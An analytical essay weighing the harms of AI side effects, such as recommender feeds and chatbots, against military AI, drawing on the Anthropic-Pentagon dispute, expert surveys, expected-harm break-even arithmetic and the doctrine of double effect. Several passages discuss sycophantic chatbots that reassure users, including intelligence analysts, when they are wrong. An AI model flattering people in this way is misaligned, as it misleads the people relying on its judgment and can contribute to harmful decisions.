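Claude has had both civilian and military uses. Millions of people use it to write and program, and in July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). The company offers government customers versions that are less likely to refuse work with classified material, but they belong to the same family of models.

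The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance would violate fundamental rights. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

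The courts disagreed about whether the designations were legal. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as retaliation for Anthropic's views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause a military operation to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not let the government blacklist a supplier as a risk if it is open about its restrictions and enforces them honestly (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, warning that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

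Both sides have a reasonable concern. A commander can't depend on a tool that may refuse an order in battle, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. But a supplier that knows its product is unreliable for some purpose has good reason to say so, and a buyer who dislikes the restrictions can choose another supplier. Anthropic's two exceptions were also narrow. They did not rule out Claude proposing targets for a person to approve, so they would not have prevented it from playing a part at Minab.

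Iranians have also used Claude to develop military and propaganda strategies, according to an Anthropic report described in The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran used Claude to target US Navy, Israeli individuals*. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Iran, so it would regard this as misuse, whereas it had agreed by contract to American military use. A general-purpose model can help with targeting much as it can help an office worker, because both jobs involve reading many documents and summarising what matters.

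Faults can also carry over between civilian and military uses. A sycophantic chatbot that reassures users about their personal quarrels when they are wrong might also reassure an intelligence analyst who is wrong about a building. Developers who reduce sycophancy for civilian users could therefore make military analysis safer, if the improvement survives any further training for military customers. They would struggle to check this, because an army is unlikely to show them the conversations that preceded a strike.

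## Whether side effects or military uses deserve more concern

Money and careers devoted to the side effects of feeds and chatbots can't also go to military AI, so anyone free to work on either has to compare them. In *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause* (2020), the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang argued that today's greatest priority should be "aligning" the algorithms in everyday products, or making them serve what people truly want. Hoang reasoned that a few algorithms largely determine what billions of people see, which shapes their health, beliefs and politics, and that companies could improve these algorithms but hardly anyone works on it.

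### The case for side effects

Hoang's main example is YouTube, where two billion people watched a billion hours of video a day, 70% of it recommended by the algorithm. That percentage overstates the algorithm's control, because people might have found many of the same videos through a search or a friend. But the premise has become more plausible since 2020, because ChatGPT also writes what it shows people, while YouTube chooses among videos that other people made.

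To show that such influence matters, Hoang points to measles, which killed 140,000 people in 2018 although a vaccine exists. Preventing a tenth of those deaths through better information would have saved 14,000 lives. Most of the victims were young children, so at 60 QALYs each the gain would be 840,000 QALYs, nearly as much as the million a year that Vendrov and Nixon estimated for all feeds. The tenth is only an assumption, though, and many children who die of measles live where vaccines and clinics are scarce, so better information alone can't get them vaccinated.

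When a commenter asked for numbers, Hoang cited a 2014 paper by Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock on an experiment in which Facebook hid some of the positive or negative posts in users' feeds for a week. Users' own posts shifted in the same emotional direction as their feeds, but the effects were tiny. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand. Hoang argued that Facebook had changed very little for a very short time, and that a thoroughly redesigned feed could do far more. Later trials give this only modest support. Six months of alternative feeds around the 2024 US election slightly changed political feelings and had no detectable effect on wellbeing.

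Hoang admits that tractability is the hardest part to estimate. A near-perfect recommender system is far out of reach, but many small changes could help, as YouTube's success in reducing the viewing of borderline videos suggests. It is less clear who should decide what counts as an improvement. Hoang's ideal feed would promote vaccination and exercise, but also effective charities, meat substitutes and lessons in thinking about probability. Users who don't share these priorities might see the feed as propaganda.

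The claim that hardly anyone works on the problem was truer in 2020 than it is now, when dozens of governments are considering age limits for social media. Hoang also took Vendrov and Nixon's low confidence in their own estimates as a sign of neglect. That is reasonable, since well-studied problems tend to have better estimates. But Vendrov and Nixon were also unsure how large the problem is, and it could turn out to be small.

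Commenters objected most to the conclusion. One wrote that Hoang had shown the work was plausibly worthwhile but hadn't shown, by direct comparison or on a common scale, that it was better than other work. They added that health and poverty already have well-known solutions that don't depend on recommender systems, and that campaigns aimed at companies probably do more for animals than targeted advertising does. Another commenter downvoted the post for calling something the greatest priority without comparing it with anything. Hoang replied that feeds have major effects on all the other causes, and that the problem is therefore at least as large in scale as any of them.

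The reply that feeds affect every cause doesn't work, because schools and electricity do too. The comparison should depend on how much of each problem better feeds would solve. The world lost roughly 2.9 billion healthy years of life to disease and injury in 2021, about 55 million of them to malaria. Feeds would need to cause only 0.03% of the total loss to account for a million years, but 1.9% to match malaria. The smaller share is easy to believe, but Hoang did not have the evidence needed to support the larger one.

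Most of Hoang's examples also concern good that feeds could do. Failing to recommend a video about vaccines is a missed opportunity, not a harmful side effect like recommending anti-vaccine propaganda. Missed opportunities can justify working on feeds, but they aren't evidence that the side effects of feeds are worse than the harm from military AI.

### The case for military uses

Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropists, recommends prioritizing military uses instead. It describes autonomous weapons as a "threat multiplier" that could make war between great powers, including nuclear war, more likely. Such a war could kill millions or billions of people, or in the worst case everyone.

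Death is also irreversible, whereas people who left Facebook felt slightly better within six weeks. This is a good reason to take weapons more seriously than their share of AI use would suggest, although a suicide after months of talking to a chatbot is just as irreversible. But AI does not cause every death in a war where it is used. At 30 QALYs a death, military AI would have to cause about 33,000 extra deaths a year to match a loss of a million QALYs. That is around a fifth of the roughly 160,000 deaths from organised violence that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted for 2024. AI could account for that large a share, but nobody has shown that it does.

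Founders Pledge therefore relies mainly on escalation. It worries that AI will speed up decisions, that officers will trust software too much, and that complex systems will fail in ways that start or widen a war. One survey casts doubt on a much-discussed version of this fear, in which AI makes nuclear-armed submarines easier to find. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median participant thought that more detectable submarines would not change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, while participants thought violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple it. They may be wrong about submarines, since there is no past case of a nuclear power losing the ability to hide them.

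Governments spend heavily on military AI, but few people study its strategic dangers, according to Founders Pledge. The largest campaign groups focus on humanitarian harm, and researchers who study nuclear stability or excessive trust in software get even less money.

International rules are weak too. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that, at the November conference in Geneva, Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday and, at the end, refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

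Weak rules increase the danger, but they are also evidence that it is hard to reduce. Founders Pledge accepts that a treaty banning autonomous weapons is not the most tractable remedy. It recommends confidence-building measures between the countries most likely to use such weapons, perhaps starting with talks between two of them. One precedent is the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other. A modern version might require uncrewed vessels to keep their distance from crewed ones. Such measures could prevent a clash between major powers, but they would do little to protect civilians when an army relies too heavily on targeting software.

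### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks, using the categories of the AI Risk Repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the spread of everyone's answers and the reasons behind them, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

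For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. A severe outcome could involve up to a million deaths. A catastrophic one meant more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or damage such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Participants first assumed that governments and organisations would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and then that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

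| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Weapons and cyberattacks look much worse than false information, but the 95% intervals overlap (15.1% to 27.5% and 8.9% to 18.1%). The average severity scores, which take all five levels into account, are almost equal, at 3.49 and 3.44 out of 5. The experts' answers for the two risks therefore differed mainly on the worst case.

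Safeguards reduced the expected severity of every risk, but each still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. With safeguards, the chance was 12% for environmental harm, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks, and 11% for inequality and unemployment. The environmental and economic harms consist largely of side effects. The environmental figure is less reliable than most because only 34 participants had relevant expertise.

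These categories only partly match the contrast between side effects and military uses. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes armies' autonomous weapons, but also criminals' malware and terrorists' biological weapons. Targeting software that mistakes a school for a barracks might belong under "lack of capability or robustness". False information counts as a side effect because its definition covers only what AI spreads inadvertently, but the study lists many other side effects separately. Adding their percentages would not give the overall chance of a catastrophe from side effects, because one disaster could fall into several categories.

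Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all participants, whatever their expertise, chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or may care about harm that the severity scale doesn't capture. The second explanation fits overreliance well, because the scale covers ten kinds of harm, including property damage and loss of privacy, but has no category for loneliness, addiction or lost skills.

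The 21% estimate covers catastrophes of very different severity, from AI weapons killing a million people to a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody. American transport regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, and by that measure a million deaths would be 130 times as bad as the $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The survey did not cover which safeguards would work or how much they would cost, so it is more useful for judging the scale of the risks than for setting priorities.

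### A break-even calculation

Expected harm offers a way to compare a steady loss with an unlikely disaster. Suppose feeds cost L QALYs a year, and a war would kill N people who each lose q QALYs. The two are equally bad in expectation when the yearly chance of the war is

p = L / (N × q)

With Vendrov and Nixon's loss of one million QALYs, a war that kills ten million people, and 30 QALYs a death to allow for victims of all ages,

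p = 1,000,000 / (10,000,000 × 30) ≈ 0.33%

Military AI does more expected harm than feeds only if it adds more than 0.33 percentage points to the yearly chance of such a war.

In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert estimated a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045, or about 0.25% a year. The median superforecaster estimated 1%, or about 0.05% a year. Both annual figures are below the break-even point, even if AI caused the entire risk. If AI increases the experts' figure by a tenth, it adds 0.025 percentage points to the annual risk, and feeds do 13 times as much expected harm as that increase.

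The result reverses if the war is larger. Williams and colleagues report forecasts from a 2022 tournament in which participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The forecasts for 2030 are equivalent to about 0.11% a year for experts and 0.056% for superforecasters. A tenth of these is 0.011% or 0.0056%. Both are above 0.0042%, the break-even point for a war of that size, so military AI would do more expected harm than side effects on either forecast.

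| Yearly loss from feeds | Break-even chance, 10 million deaths | Break-even chance, 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 QALYs | 0.0033% | 0.00004% |
| 1 million QALYs | 0.33% | 0.0042% |
| 100 million QALYs | 33% | 0.42% |

The rows cover the range that Vendrov and Nixon thought possible. If AI adds a tenth to the forecasts, military AI is worse throughout the top row and feeds are worse throughout the bottom row. In the middle row, which is worse depends on the size of the war.

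The inputs are weak on both sides. Nobody knows whether AI raises the risk of nuclear war by a tenth, a hundredth or nothing, and it might even lower the risk by catching false alarms. The million QALYs are mostly a missed benefit, and they leave out chatbots and scoring tools. Everyday products also have a tail risk, because they might gradually deprive people of influence over their societies. Readers who agree with Scanlon that mild losses to many people can't outweigh a few deaths would put war first regardless of the totals.

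A donor also needs to know what money can change. Williams and colleagues asked about a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. Experts thought that it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%, and that spending $500 million on promoting it would raise the chance of its creation from 15% to 25%. With a 5% risk of ten million deaths, the money would save

10% × 25% × 5% × 10,000,000 = 12,500 lives

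on average, or 375,000 QALYs, at about $1,300 each. The superforecasters' answers imply about $14,000 each.

Vendrov and Nixon's lowest scores imply that one more person working on feeds saves 100 QALYs a year. At $150,000 a year for that person, each QALY costs $1,500, close to the experts' figure for the network. Their highest scores imply $47 per QALY. All of these figures are based on guesses, so the near-match is a coincidence, but it gives donors no reason to dismiss either option. The network would also be useful whether or not AI makes nuclear war more likely.

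### Whether intending a harm makes it worse

Some people would put military AI first even if the expected harms were equal, because weapons hurt people on purpose. Philosophers study this idea as the doctrine of double effect, which they trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. According to the doctrine, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good.

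The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the standard example, in which two bombers kill the same number of civilians. A terror bomber kills them to weaken the enemy's resolve. A tactical bomber attacks a military target and expects civilians nearby to die. Many people think the terror bomber acts wrongly but the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly.

Not intending the civilian deaths he foresees is not enough to excuse the tactical bomber. The traditional doctrine of double effect also requires that the act be good or neutral in itself, that the harm not be the means to the good effect, and that the good be important enough to justify the harm. Michael Walzer adds that agents must accept some risk or loss themselves to reduce the harm. A video company whose autoplay feature keeps teenagers awake an extra hour may satisfy the conditions about intention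 and still act wrongly. The extra entertainment is probably worth less than the lost sleep, and the company could switch autoplay off at midnight by giving up some advertising revenue.

The doctrine also fails to distinguish social media feeds from weapons. Armies mostly intend to harm enemy fighters, which many people accept in self-defence. The military harms that worry people most, such as civilian deaths and accidental escalation, are often side effects, like the harms from feeds.

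The case against feeds is stronger under Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine. Quinn asks whether an agent harms people by deliberately involving them in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose. The harm itself need not be useful. The tactical bomber would be just as successful if the civilians were elsewhere, but the video company needs the teenager to be watching at midnight. On this view, the company's conduct is harder to justify than an equal harm to bystanders, although the teenager's choice to watch makes it somewhat easier to justify.

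Quinn was responding to the problem of closeness, which is that some harms are so tightly bound to an agent's means that calling them unintended seems artificial. People's moral opinions can also influence what they count as intended. In a 2003 experiment by Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will harm the environment, and says he doesn't care about the environment. Of the people who read this, 82% said he harmed it intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. If people call a harm intended because they disapprove of it, the intention can't explain their disapproval.

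Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, see no moral difference between intended and foreseen harm of the same size. Scanlon rejects the doctrine of double effect for another reason. He thinks a bad intention shows what is wrong with a person's reasoning but doesn't make an otherwise permissible act wrong. Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, argues against Scanlon that the doctrine helps with hard cases in which innocent people die.

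Even if Cavanaugh is right, the doctrine mainly governs what people may do themselves. A donor who chooses between preventing 100 murders and preventing 100 fatal accidents causes neither, and the victims lose as much in both cases. Someone could still count intended harm as, say, twice as bad, which would lower the break-even chance of war from 0.33% to 0.17%. That change is small compared with Vendrov and Nixon's range, whose highest value is 10,000 times its lowest. The doubling also wouldn't apply to a war that began by accident.

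People may already give intention too much weight when setting priorities. In Ames and Fiske's *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), people judged intended harms to be worse than identical unintended ones, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. They also gave intended harms higher monetary values. Their desire to blame someone statistically accounted for the whole difference. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, Ames and Fiske think this tendency may help explain why policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism compared with malnutrition and global warming.

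Legal training does not seem to remove the bias. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges and attorneys also rated intentional harms as more severe than accidental ones, although the range of harms was equivalent. The difference was larger among them than among people without legal training, because they rated accidental harms as less severe.

Intention can still help predict how a harm will develop, since people who merely tolerate a harm are easier to deter than people who want it. A forecast of future harm should account for this, but then giving intended harm extra weight would count the same fact twice, unless one thinks intended harm is worse in itself.

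### Shared causes

Some of the same pressures lead to both side effects and military harm, which suggests working on those pressures instead of ranking the two. A company may release a flattering chatbot because it fears losing users to a rival, and an army may deploy poorly tested software because it fears falling behind an enemy. From Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective, the company and the army are both responding to incentives that no single engineer or officer controls.

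The Delphi study covers this under "competitive dynamics", which includes races among both AI developers and states. Experts thought pragmatic safeguards would cut its chance of catastrophe from 16.6% to 7%, a larger proportional fall than for weapons and cyberattacks. They may have believed races are easier to restrain, but Saeri and colleagues say their design can't show why some risks fell more than others. One expert doubted that technical fixes could do much about the centralisation of power, since the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to benefit from it.

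Some remedies, such as independent tests for sycophancy, could help with both kinds of harm. Founders Pledge adds that military competition could make AI less safe in general. If so, slowing an arms race would also benefit civilians.

Even if the two risks share causes, they may need different remedies. A government can fine a company that skips a safety assessment, but no one has that authority over a nuclear power. Governments also buy military AI, so they may resist limits that they would impose on a social media company. The military exemption in the EU's AI Act and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggest as much. Someone who wants to restrain competition in general would still have to choose which of these institutions to work on.

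Feeds might also make war more likely. Hoang suggested that YouTube recommends some videos that anger and radicalise people because such videos keep them watching, and that this increases international tension and so the risk of nuclear war. If so, part of the harm from war would be a side effect of feeds.

In forecasts by Williams and colleagues, the median expert saw a 5% chance of violent conflict between Russia and NATO, which would raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe from 5% to 15%. If anger stirred up by feeds accounts for a tenth of the chance of conflict, or half a percentage point, removing it would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.05 percentage points. For a war that kills ten million people, that reduction would save an expected 158,000 QALYs before 2045, or about 8,000 a year, which is less than 1% of Vendrov and Nixon's estimate for feeds. If the war killed 800 million,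 the figure would be 80 times as large.

No measurement supports the tenth. The large American experiments on feeds measured hostility between political parties, not between countries, and found small effects or none. Leaders also decide on war for reasons that have little to do with what the public watches, though an angry public can make it harder for them to back down. Researchers could test part of Hoang's suggestion by varying how much hostile material about a rival country people see during a crisis, then asking whether they would support a compromise.
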